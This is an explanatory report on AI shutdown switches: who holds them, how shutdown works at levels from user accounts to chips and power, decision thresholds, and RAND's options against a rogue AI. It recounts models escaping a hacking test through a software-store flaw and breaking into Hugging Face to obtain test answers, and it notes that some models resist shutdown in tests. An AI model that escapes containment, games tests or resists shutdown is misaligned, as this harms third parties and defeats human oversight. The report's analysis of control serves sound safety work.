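# Who should hold the shutdown switch for AI systems

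## What an AI shutdown switch is and why it matters who holds it

An AI shutdown switch is any arrangement that lets people quickly stop an AI system. Journalists and politicians also call it a kill switch, an off switch or a red button. People usually want one because they fear a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the company that built or runs it and the company cannot readily correct it. Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which come from a small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

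No AI shutdown switch exists as a device, although the term suggests one. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, explained to Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that a factory has one big switch that shuts off every machine, but that in AI it is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". Powerful AI systems run on many computers at once, so nobody can shut them down by pulling a single plug. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) makes this point about the whole industry.

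An AI shutdown switch can take the form of a set of people with powers. The holder is the person or body with the authority to order a shutdown. The operator is the party that can physically or technically carry out the order, and it need not be the holder. McNeilly (2026) reports in *The New News in AI* that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, and that Anthropic said this forced it to take both down for everyone. In this case, the government was the holder and Anthropic was the operator.

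### Four different things to stop

People who want to "stop AI" may mean any of four things, with very different costs.

The smallest kind of shutdown stops one task. For example, a company can end a test or cut off a single misbehaving agent (an AI model that takes actions by itself, such as running programs) without its customers noticing.

Withdrawing a model from users is a bigger step, as Anthropic's customers found in June. But the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, stay on the company's computers, where staff can keep running it. The model most responsible for the worst incident of 2026 never had outside users, so withdrawal was not an option.

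Halting training prevents the creation of a new or stronger model but does not affect models that are already running. OpenAI halted training for some of its models in the summer of 2026.

A general pause in AI development applies to every company at once, whether or not any particular system has misbehaved. In August 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies made a milder request, asking the US government to help build the tools to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). A general pause requires laws or treaties, which legislators can debate for months. But an order to stop a particular system that is attacking somebody's network has to come within hours, so it must be settled in advance who can give it.

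### From the red button to the kill switch

AI researchers first treated the shutdown switch, or "red button", as a technical problem. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University published "Safely Interruptible Agents", about machines that learn by collecting rewards. If a human operator keeps interrupting such a machine just as it is about to earn a reward, it may learn to avoid the interruption, for instance by disabling the button. Orseau and Armstrong wanted a learning method that would not lead the machine to prevent interruptions or to seek them, as the World Economic Forum's *Now scientists are building a ‘kill switch’ for Artificial Intelligence* explained at the time. "Safely Interruptible Agents" dealt only with whether the button would work and did not discuss who should control it.

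Ten years later, on April 15, 2026, Fox Business broadcast an interview in which Maria Bartiromo asked President Donald Trump about Mythos, an Anthropic model. Cybersecurity experts had warned that week that it could supercharge attacks on banks (Chiacu and Heavey, *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks*, 2026). Bartiromo asked back to back whether government should have some safeguards and whether there should be "a kill switch for some of these AI agents". Trump answered, "There should be but let me say we're leading in AI" (Senate Democrats, *TRANSCRIPT*, 2026). His answer gives little support to any particular design, and he did not mention who would control the switch. The next day, the campaigner Anthony Aguirre still called the president "exactly right" and asked for an off-switch built into AI chips (Future of Life Institute, *FLI's President and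 CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'*, 2026).

An incident in July turned the idea into legislation. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit flaws in software, with some of its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. The models could install software packages through an internal store, which should have been their only route to the internet. They found a previously unknown flaw in the store and used it to get out. They then identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the test's answers and broke in to get them. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, also took part.

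Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI connected it to its own models. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face counted "tens of thousands of automated actions". OpenAI found no purpose behind them beyond passing the test. Anthropic then checked its own records and found three cases since April in which its Claude models had got into outside companies' systems through an internet connection that a vendor had left open.

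Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Several AI companies had already agreed to show US authorities new models before release, but DW noted that this agreement was voluntary and would not stop a model still in testing.

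### What the public wants, and from whom

Americans were uneasy about AI well before July. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63% of adults surveyed in February held that view. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% said the same in an AP-NORC poll released in October. The two polls offered slightly different answer choices, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the break-in changed many people's minds about the speed of AI development. Most adults were also concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on September 30. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier,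 2026) cites a Politico poll in which six in ten adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will "someday destroy humanity".

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters conducted on June 10 and 11. 86% of respondents agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch and 6% disagreed, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. These results probably overstate support, because the institute is an advocacy group, it recruited participants from opt-in online panels, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. The statement was also hard to oppose because it didn't specify how the switch would work, what it would cost or who would hold it.

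None of these pollsters asked who should be able to order a shutdown. The closest questions are about regulation, and the answers depend heavily on the options offered. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters from December 2025 on who should oversee AI. The tech industry came first with 28%, ahead of state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%), but the three government options total 61%. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between government-led and company-led safety standards, 62% chose government and 24% chose companies. The two polls probably found much the same opinion, but Fox split the government answer into three options.

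Public support for an international holder is less clear. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 1,002 registered voters surveyed by Fox in May 2026 split 51% to 49% on whether the US should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. Yet in an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, adults most wanted three bodies to determine how advanced AI develops: international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations. Companies came fourth. Perhaps people prefer the idea of involving scientists to that of involving foreign governments.

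Many people distrust both AI companies and the government to handle AI. Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a May poll reported by CBS News (2026), 78% said AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power, and two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control, but few thought either party would handle AI better, and 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling it.

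Quinnipiac also found that 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents doing harm by themselves. A shutdown switch addresses the second worry by giving some human a new power, so the majority who worry more about human misuse have reason to care who holds the switch.

### The four jobs behind one button

Using an AI shutdown switch involves four jobs: noticing that a system is misbehaving, deciding that the trouble justifies a shutdown, carrying out that decision, and later deciding whether the system may run again. Proposals for a kill switch easily overlook the last power, called restart authority. OpenAI did all four jobs itself in the summer of 2026, and readers can follow them by date in the technical report it published that August.

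| Date in 2026 | Job | What happened at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | Detecting | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | Deciding | After a security alert, on-call staff advise that the test run need not stop |
| July 7 | Restarting | Hacking tests resume after an outage and repairs |
| July 8–13 | None | Models reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face |
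| July 19–20 | Detecting, deciding | A new alert leads staff to the models, and OpenAI stops the tests |
| July 23–29 | Carrying out | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives in stages |

Detection failed even though OpenAI staff had come across the message board in May. The leaders who handled the security incident in early July did not know what the board meant. OpenAI's best warning system, a monitor that reads the models' written reasoning, was not running on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

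The June 27 decision is the clearest case of someone looking at the evidence and letting the system run. A shutdown needs a trigger, an event or finding that permits or requires it. Here the possible trigger was an alert that something was scanning OpenAI's internal network, but in a test of hacking skill, scanning a network looks much like normal test activity. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of the early signals. It is doubtful that stopping that one run would have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI fixed the flaw it knew about and restarted the tests on July 7, and the models took one day to find another flaw, through which they escaped. The restart may have been the worse mistake.

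Carrying out a shutdown order can be harder than it sounds. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." But OpenAI, which controlled its own machines, still found one more version of the model family on July 29, ten days after it began stopping the tests. Hugging Face had detected the intruders and removed them from its servers, but it could not stop the models where they ran.

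Several bodies could share control of the switch. A government laboratory could watch for trouble, a minister could order a shutdown, the company could carry it out, and a court could rule on the restart. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

### Missed and wrongful shutdowns

The holder of a shutdown switch can fail in two ways. A missed shutdown is a failure to stop a system that should have been stopped, as at OpenAI between June 27 and July 19. A wrongful shutdown stops a system that should have been left running, by mistake or for an improper purpose. Some critics fear the switch more than the harm it is meant to prevent, as in the title of a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026).

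When the evidence is ambiguous, a holder who stops systems more readily will miss fewer dangerous ones but stop more harmless ones. After July, OpenAI lowered its own threshold for stopping. When its most severe alarms go off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That means more needless pauses, which a company can tolerate during an internal test but which would be more disruptive for a hospital or bank that depends on the model.

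How readily a holder uses the switch depends on how much they would suffer from each kind of mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that a missed shutdown does 99 units of harm and a needless one does 1. Stopping the system is then worthwhile, on average, whenever the chance that it is out of control is above 1%. Now suppose a company decides, and it bears all the harm of a needless shutdown but only 4 of the 99 units from a missed one, because most of that damage falls on strangers. It will wait until the chance reaches 20%. An official who would be blamed for all 99 units, but who feels only a tenth of the company's loss from a needless shutdown, will stop the system at about 0.1%. Even if both are honest and well informed, they will disagree whenever the chance is between 0.1% and 20%.

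Vermeer told Hall that for the companies, "The incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", since a company that shuts down its system loses money and falls behind its competitors. Companies therefore can't be relied on to shut down a system when they should, although their reluctance does protect users from needless shutdowns.

A government is in the opposite position only some of the time. Trump said "There should be" and then immediately boasted about leading China, and an official who sees AI as a race between countries has his own reason to leave a dangerous system running. The same official could also order a shutdown to punish a company that had crossed him. Better evidence about the system's danger would not prevent that, because danger would not be his reason for stopping it.

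## What a shutdown can cut off, and who controls each part

An AI system needs software, chips, a building, network connections and electricity, and taking away any one of these can stop or isolate it. Different organizations control them, so a shutdown order may have to go to a company that had no part in building the model. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 brief by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), therefore sorts shutdown mechanisms by "intervention level". Each level has at least one "intervention owner", CSET's term for the operator, which may not have developed the technology or own it.

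Operators can also choose how much to cut off. On a network, they can block one address or cut the connections between many. In a data center, they can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

### From one account to the power supply

The table applies CSET's approach to seven levels. The speeds are rough estimates of how long an operator needs to carry out an order after accepting it. They exclude the time needed to find the system, which can be much longer.

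| Level | What the operator cuts | How fast | Operator | What else stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User account | One customer's access to a model | Seconds to minutes | The company offering the model | The customer's legitimate work |
| Model service | Everyone's access to a model | Minutes to hours | The company offering the model, or a cloud provider reselling it | Every product built on the model |
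| Running process | One program that runs the model or acts on its outputs | Seconds | Whoever runs the server or the agent software | Other tasks in the same process |
| Chip | One processor or a group of them | Minutes, by hand | Data center staff | Other programs on those chips |
| Data center | All computers in a building | Minutes in an emergency, hours if orderly | The building's operator, often a cloud provider | Other tenants' websites, records and services |
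| Network | The system's connections to the outside | Minutes for one address, longer for many | Internet providers, cloud providers or the victims themselves | Other services at the same addresses |
| Power supply | Electricity to the building | Seconds, unless backup power takes over | The building's operator or the electricity company | Everything in the building, perhaps neighbors too |

Suspending an account usually does the least damage. The software company Salesforce's MuleSoft business sells a more precise version, called "Agent Kill Switch". Scribner reports that it can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account, and block the credentials the agent needs, such as passwords and digital keys. Salesforce says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That can only be true of agents that depend on those credentials, because an agent could still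 use other passwords it had stolen.

An agent has two parts, which often run in different places. The model runs on the servers of its developer or a cloud provider. The program that turns the model's answers into actions, called a harness, may run on the customer's computer. Cutting off either part stops the agent. But malicious software that the agent has already installed on a victim's computer can keep running if it doesn't need the model.

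Cloud providers, which rent out computers, are probably the most useful operators outside the AI companies. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways of controlling AI through its hardware, from "speculative" to "currently deployable". Cutting off a cloud customer got the top rating because providers do it routinely. They also keep billing records of how many chips each customer uses and for how long, which can help locate a system. But customers can move to a provider in a less strict country, and providers have no control over computers that people own themselves.

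An AI system disconnected from the network can't reach anybody, but it keeps running, and someone may reconnect it by mistake. Large data centers usually have batteries and generators, so they may keep running for hours or days after the grid supply is cut. A government therefore can't count on the electricity company for a quick shutdown if the data center's operator refuses to cooperate.

Feldgoise and colleagues advise using the least disruptive action that will halt the incident. The holder has to find the source of the problem, who controls the relevant part and how to contact them, and then check that the action worked. Without an up-to-date list of operators, the holder will lose time during an emergency and may choose a broader shutdown than necessary because its operator is easier to reach.

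### Chips that need permission to keep running

A government with no control over a data center might still be able to disable the chips inside it. Three manufacturers, in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, dominated production of advanced chips as of 2023, so a shutdown mechanism added at their factories would be in most new advanced chips, wherever they were shipped.

The idea grew out of efforts to stop smuggling. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a simple version called offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it has an up-to-date digital license. A smuggled chip would become useless without one. A regulator who learned of a dangerous capability could also stop a chip by withholding its next license.

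A chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip, and could block a signal telling it to stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) says that an expiring license is the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. If the owner blocks the license's renewal, the license runs out and the chip stops.

Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) contains the most detailed design. It works in four steps:

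1. A security block on the chip generates a random number, which goes to the licensing authority.
2. The authority returns a license for that number, signed with a secret key. Since the number is new each time, the owner can't reuse an old license.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and tops up a usage allowance.
4. The allowance falls as the chip computes. When it reaches zero, the block halts the circuits it controls and the chip no longer works.

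Petrie would spread thousands of these blocks across each chip to make them hard to bypass. They would take up little room, since each needs about 40,000 transistors. Adding 10,000 blocks to a chip such as Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors, would take 400 million more. Ansari describes a gentler design that would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance.

The length of the license determines how fast the switch works. If licenses last 30 days and the authority decides at a random moment not to renew one, the chip will run for another 15 days on average. That may be good enough against smuggling, but not against a system that is attacking somebody's network. Mark Nitzberg suggested to Hall that chips could require a message from the authorities every minute, so that withholding the message would stop the chips almost at once. But then an outage of a few minutes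 at the authority would stop every chip that relied on it.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), an early survey of these ideas, also warned that the power to disable chips remotely could be deliberately misused by officials, or hijacked by criminals or even a misaligned AI system. Sastry and colleagues thought remote enforcement might be justified only if the expected harm from AI was extremely high, and only for a specific subset of AI development.

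Chip off-switches were still not ready in 2026. Ansari placed them in the "requires R&D" category, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. If chip companies had started in April 2026, when he published, the switches would have been widespread between late 2031 and 2034. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) likewise describes hardware enforcement as mostly policy proposals. It recommends a control that can slow a chip by degrees, so that the holder can do more than run it at full speed or shut it off.

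There may be a quicker route for chips already in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that manufacturers could add licenses by updating the chips' built-in software. A government that wanted to break these licenses would very likely succeed, although security cameras around the chips might reveal the attempt.

The Chip Security Act, the main chip bill in Congress, is meant to reveal whether exported chips have been smuggled, and it doesn't require an off-switch. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, claims that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause the page quotes only bars anyone from reading the act as requiring one. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill in March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*). By December 8 the House had added it to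 its annual defense bill, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

Chip tracking could still help with a shutdown, since somebody has to find a system before cutting its power. The US chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

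Nvidia opposes remote disabling. Its 2025 post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* points out that its processors are in CT scanners, MRI machines and air-traffic radar systems. This is a good argument against putting off-switches in every Nvidia product, but a law could require them only in chips for AI data centers.

Foreign buyers, by contrast, object that another country could switch off their computers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked or remotely disabled, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Ansari considers the politics of remote disabling a bigger obstacle than the engineering. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown might reassure buyers, but he found no detailed design for such a system.

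### Where a shutdown order stops working

The developer loses control of a model once other people have its weights. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download. They can later close accounts and withdraw their own service, but people with a copy can keep using the model. Thieves could do the same with stolen weights, and would have more reason to hide where they were running it. Shutting down one copy doesn't affect the others. The main practical limit is that the most capable models need many advanced chips, so fewer places can run them.

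Licensed chips would solve this problem slowly, if at all. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that data center chips already in circulation will keep working for a long time, even if every new chip has controls. It also mentions military and industrial systems that run without a permanent internet connection. Periodic licenses could cover these systems, but the licenses would work poorly as emergency switches because of the long intervals between renewals.

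A system spread over several countries creates a legal problem even when everyone knows where it is. Each operator answers to the government of the country it works in. If one country shuts down its part, the rest can keep running, and the developer may be able to move the work elsewhere.

The holder may also be reluctant to stop a system that other people depend on. If a hospital uses a model to sort urgent cases, or a grid company uses one to balance supply and demand, a shutdown could hurt people within minutes. Shutting down a data center may also cut off patient records or payment systems unrelated to the dangerous model. Gartner, a consultancy, advises companies in its 2026 note *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI* to make sure their business processes survive if an AI supplier has to go offline. If companies did this, the holder could order a shutdown with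 less fear of the side effects.

In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Scribner reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. This is a reason to put some of the controls where the model can't reach them, such as a separate network device or a power switch that only staff can operate.

### The same model at home and abroad

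Suppose a customer of an American AI company uses its model to break into businesses and steal their records. After a victim complains, the company traces the attacks to the customer's account and suspends it. The customer's agent then stops at its next request to the model. If the customer returns under a false name, the company can block the internet addresses or the harness the customer uses. Other customers notice little or no change from either the suspension or the blocks.

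Stronger measures would make things worse. Withdrawing the model would stop the attacker, but it would also cut off every honest user. Disconnecting a chip might not stop the attacker, because a large service runs on many chips and would send the attacker's next request to another one. Closing a data center has the same weakness if the company uses several. In this case the company has the information and the means to stop the attacker with fairly little disruption, so it makes sense for it to act without waiting for an order.

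If the customer instead runs a stolen copy of the weights on rented servers in another country, the company has no account to suspend. Withdrawing the model would cut off the company's own customers, but the stolen copy would keep running. OpenAI's central system for halting its own jobs also could not stop a copy on someone else's servers.

The foreign cloud provider is now the operator. It can end the rental in minutes, by choice or on its government's orders. If neither will act, the American government can ask American internet providers to block the servers' addresses, which protects victims until the attacker changes the addresses. Cutting the power would require help from the data center or the government there.

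A chip license issued by an American authority could give the Americans some power abroad. The authority would have to learn which chips were running the model and then wait for their licenses to expire. Any other customers renting the same chips would lose them too. If the provider had bought its chips before the licensing rules began, there would be no license to withhold. Even after a successful shutdown, the attacker might have another copy of the model.

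### Drastic options against a system that has spread worldwide

The worst case is a rogue AI that copies itself around the world. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three responses to a system that threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. He considered only measures that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out quickly and alone.

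The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would send out electromagnetic pulses that can burn out electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Even then, the AI might survive, because a windowless metal building weakens the pulse tenfold and data centers may have similar protection. The pulses could also wreck the power grids that people would need to fight back, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this option may not be viable.

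Shutting down the internet would aim to stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. Vermeer looked at three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** Networks constantly tell each other which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone providers withdrew these announcements at once, nearly the entire internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need control over almost all of those providers, and most are probably based abroad.
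- **Domain names.** Twelve organizations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine have their headquarters on US territory and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so this may be the most manageable target. Stored copies of the records would keep many lookups working for about a day, however, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
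- **Physical connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points, where networks meet, along with key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points, as well as satellites and private cables, and the AI could use whatever remained.

At best, these measures would contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove every copy without using the internet, while banks, public safety services and industrial control systems also struggled without it.

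The third response is to send other AI programs after the rogue one. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power it needs, and "hunter/killer" programs, which would track it down and delete it. The hunters could use whole data centers, while the rogue AI might have to steal its computing power. But to win, a hunter might need as much independence as its target, and people could lose control of it too. Vermeer calls these AI tools highly speculative, but thinks they are more likely to work than the other two options.

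Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has already spread worldwide, so prevention is essential. This is a serious objection to giving one country a global shutdown switch, but it has little bearing on local switches, because he deliberately left out measures such as cutting power to particular data centers. He told Hall that local interventions could be enough for the kinds of incidents seen so far. For a system that crosses borders, he recommends rapid local, national and regional action, which governments and companies would have to plan together in advance.

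## Deciding when to shut a system down

The people who control nuclear weapons have long faced a problem much like the one facing whoever holds a shutdown switch. A nuclear weapon must always work when a legitimate leader orders its use and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma" and examined it in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), his book on the control of US nuclear weapons. The two demands conflict because a lock that keeps a rogue officer from firing a missile may also stop a loyal one. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Scott Sagan, another scholar of nuclear weapons, as saying that political leaders had asked the military "to do the impossible".

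Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, explain that each nuclear-armed state strikes its own balance between "always" being able to launch and "never" launching without permission. A state that leans toward "always" accepts a greater risk of unauthorized use. At the extreme, it might build a "dead hand" system, which would launch missiles even if the country's leaders were dead. Rules requiring two people to agree on a step lean toward "never", as would a rule that several holders must agree before an AI shutdown.

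For an AI shutdown switch, "always" means no missed shutdowns and "never" means no wrongful ones. A company can usually restart an AI system that it stopped by mistake, whereas a mistaken nuclear strike can't be undone. A missed shutdown is more likely to be permanent, for instance if the system copies itself to computers that nobody can find. The holder of an AI switch should therefore usually lean further toward "always" than a nuclear commander would. How far depends on how much harm the shutdown could prevent and how much it would cause.

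### How strong the evidence has to be

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the harm that a shutdown would prevent if it is, and C the harm that the shutdown would cause. Stopping the system prevents pL of harm on average, so the holder should stop it when pL is greater than C, which means when p is greater than C/L. The shutdown causes C whether or not the danger is real, since users lose the service either way.

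The switch may also fail. If it works with probability q, and C is the same whether or not it works, the holder should act when pqL exceeds C. This raises the threshold for p from C/L to C/(qL), so the holder needs stronger evidence to use an unreliable switch.

This table uses invented figures to compare what is best for society as a whole with what is best for a company that bears most of the cost of a shutdown but only a tenth of the harm from a disaster.

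| Whose losses count | C | L | Threshold if the switch always works | Threshold if it works half the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone's | $1 billion | $200 billion | 0.5% | 1% |
| The company's own | $0.8 billion | At most $20 billion | 4% | 8% |

If the evidence puts the danger at 2% and the switch is reliable, a shutdown prevents $4 billion of harm on average and costs $1 billion, so society gains $3 billion. But it would prevent at most $0.4 billion of harm to the company and cost the company $0.8 billion, so the company leaves the system running. Making the company liable for more of the harm would help, but it would have to bear $160 billion of the $200 billion before its threshold for shutting down fell to 0.5%, and few companies could pay that much.

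The value of q depends on who holds the switch. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and lawfully stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity. One obstacle is on-site backup power, which kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. A company that can halt jobs on its own servers has a much higher q. So a company could reasonably act on some dangers that a government could not, even if both cared equally about the public. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

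Nobody can measure p or L precisely. If one adviser thinks a disaster would cost $200 billion and another thinks $20 billion, their thresholds differ by a factor of ten before they have looked at any evidence about the system. The rule won't settle that argument, but it shows that they disagree about L. It also shows why "we're not sure it's dangerous" is a poor reason to leave a system running when L is very large.

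Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley told Hall that people may have to decide before they have all the information. One remedy is to agree on the trigger in advance, in a law or in a company's own procedures. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer". He thinks of a kill switch as a set of actions that can stop, isolate or safely degrade a system.

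### Acting now or waiting for more evidence

L includes only the harm that a shutdown can still prevent, so it usually shrinks while the holder waits. OpenAI stopped its tests only after its models had broken into Hugging Face, so the shutdown could only prevent further damage. Delay can also reduce q, because the system may copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

On the other hand, waiting gives investigators time to find out whether the danger is real. Take the invented case again, with a 2% chance of danger and a reliable switch, and suppose that one more day would settle the question for certain:

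- Stopping at once gains society $3 billion on average, as before.
- If the preventable harm falls from $200 billion to $100 billion during that day, waiting gains about $2 billion, so it is better to stop at once.
- If the preventable harm falls only to $180 billion, waiting gains about $3.6 billion. It is then better to wait, because society will probably avoid a needless shutdown.

The break-even point is about $151 billion, which means that even a perfect answer tomorrow is not worth waiting for if more than a quarter of the preventable harm would occur during the delay. Real investigations, like OpenAI's, are slower and less conclusive.

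The holder can often do better than either by pausing the system during the investigation. If the first day of the shutdown accounts for $0.1 billion of the $1 billion cost, a one-day pause followed by a restart or a full shutdown gains about $3.9 billion. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alarms follows this logic. Pausing only works if it costs little and somebody is willing to restart the system after a false alarm. If restarting takes weeks of argument, the pause costs almost as much as a full shutdown.

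### What users lose in a shutdown

C includes the developer's lost sales, but customers may bear much of it. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations and workflows worldwide, and that organizations need a plan for one.

The US government's order in June, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models, was a small example of a sudden shutdown. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Customers lost access immediately, according to CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*.

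The June shutdown could have been much more disruptive. Fable 5, one of the two models shut down, had been on general release for only three days, so few businesses can have depended on it. Anthropic kept all its other models running, so customers could switch to Opus 4.8, which was already answering some of the sensitive questions that Fable 5 was not supposed to handle. The shutdown is therefore weak evidence of how much disruption would follow from withdrawing a model that businesses have used for a year, and even weaker evidence for withdrawing every model a company offers.

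Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that companies are asking for contracts that let them stop a supplier's AI. She adds that large companies don't always know when a supplier has turned on an AI feature in software they already use. A company that doesn't know this can't estimate what a shutdown would cost it, and a government would be even less able to.

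Bhargava also says that building shutdown functions into AI systems is costly and burdensome. That expense matters when lawmakers decide whether to require a switch, but it shouldn't affect C in an emergency, because the developer has already spent the money by then.

As people come to rely on AI, C will rise. If it rose from $1 billion to $10 billion in the invented example, society's threshold would rise from 0.5% to 5%, and a holder would be right to tolerate dangers that would previously have justified a shutdown. The holder can limit this effect by using measures short of a full shutdown. Bhargava describes a graduated response in which an operator slows a system down and stops it completely only if the risk is catastrophic. Software like the tool Scribner describes, which can halt one agent or one session, lowers C without lowering L if that agent is the only one causing trouble. But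 if the holder underestimates the extent of the problem, a narrow stop will leave other agents causing trouble.

### Why a machine might leave its off switch alone

The calculations so far have assumed that the AI system doesn't resist being shut down. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist, since it usually can't achieve the goal once it's switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This problem is hard to design away. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems which suggest that machines meeting some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so.

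*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) proposes a way around this. It analyzes what a machine would do if its only aim was to benefit a human but it wasn't sure what she wanted.

In the game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to its owner. U is negative if the action would harm her, and the robot doesn't know its value. The robot can act at once and bypass the off switch, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields zero. Or it can propose the action and wait, and then the owner either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for zero. The robot's incentive to leave the switch alone is:

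Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

E means the average over all the values the robot thinks U might have, and π(U) is the probability that the owner will allow an action worth U. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of acting at once or switching off, whichever is better. If Δ is positive, the robot waits.

An owner who always decides correctly will allow every good action and stop every bad one. Waiting then has no downside for the robot and may prevent a mistake, so Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

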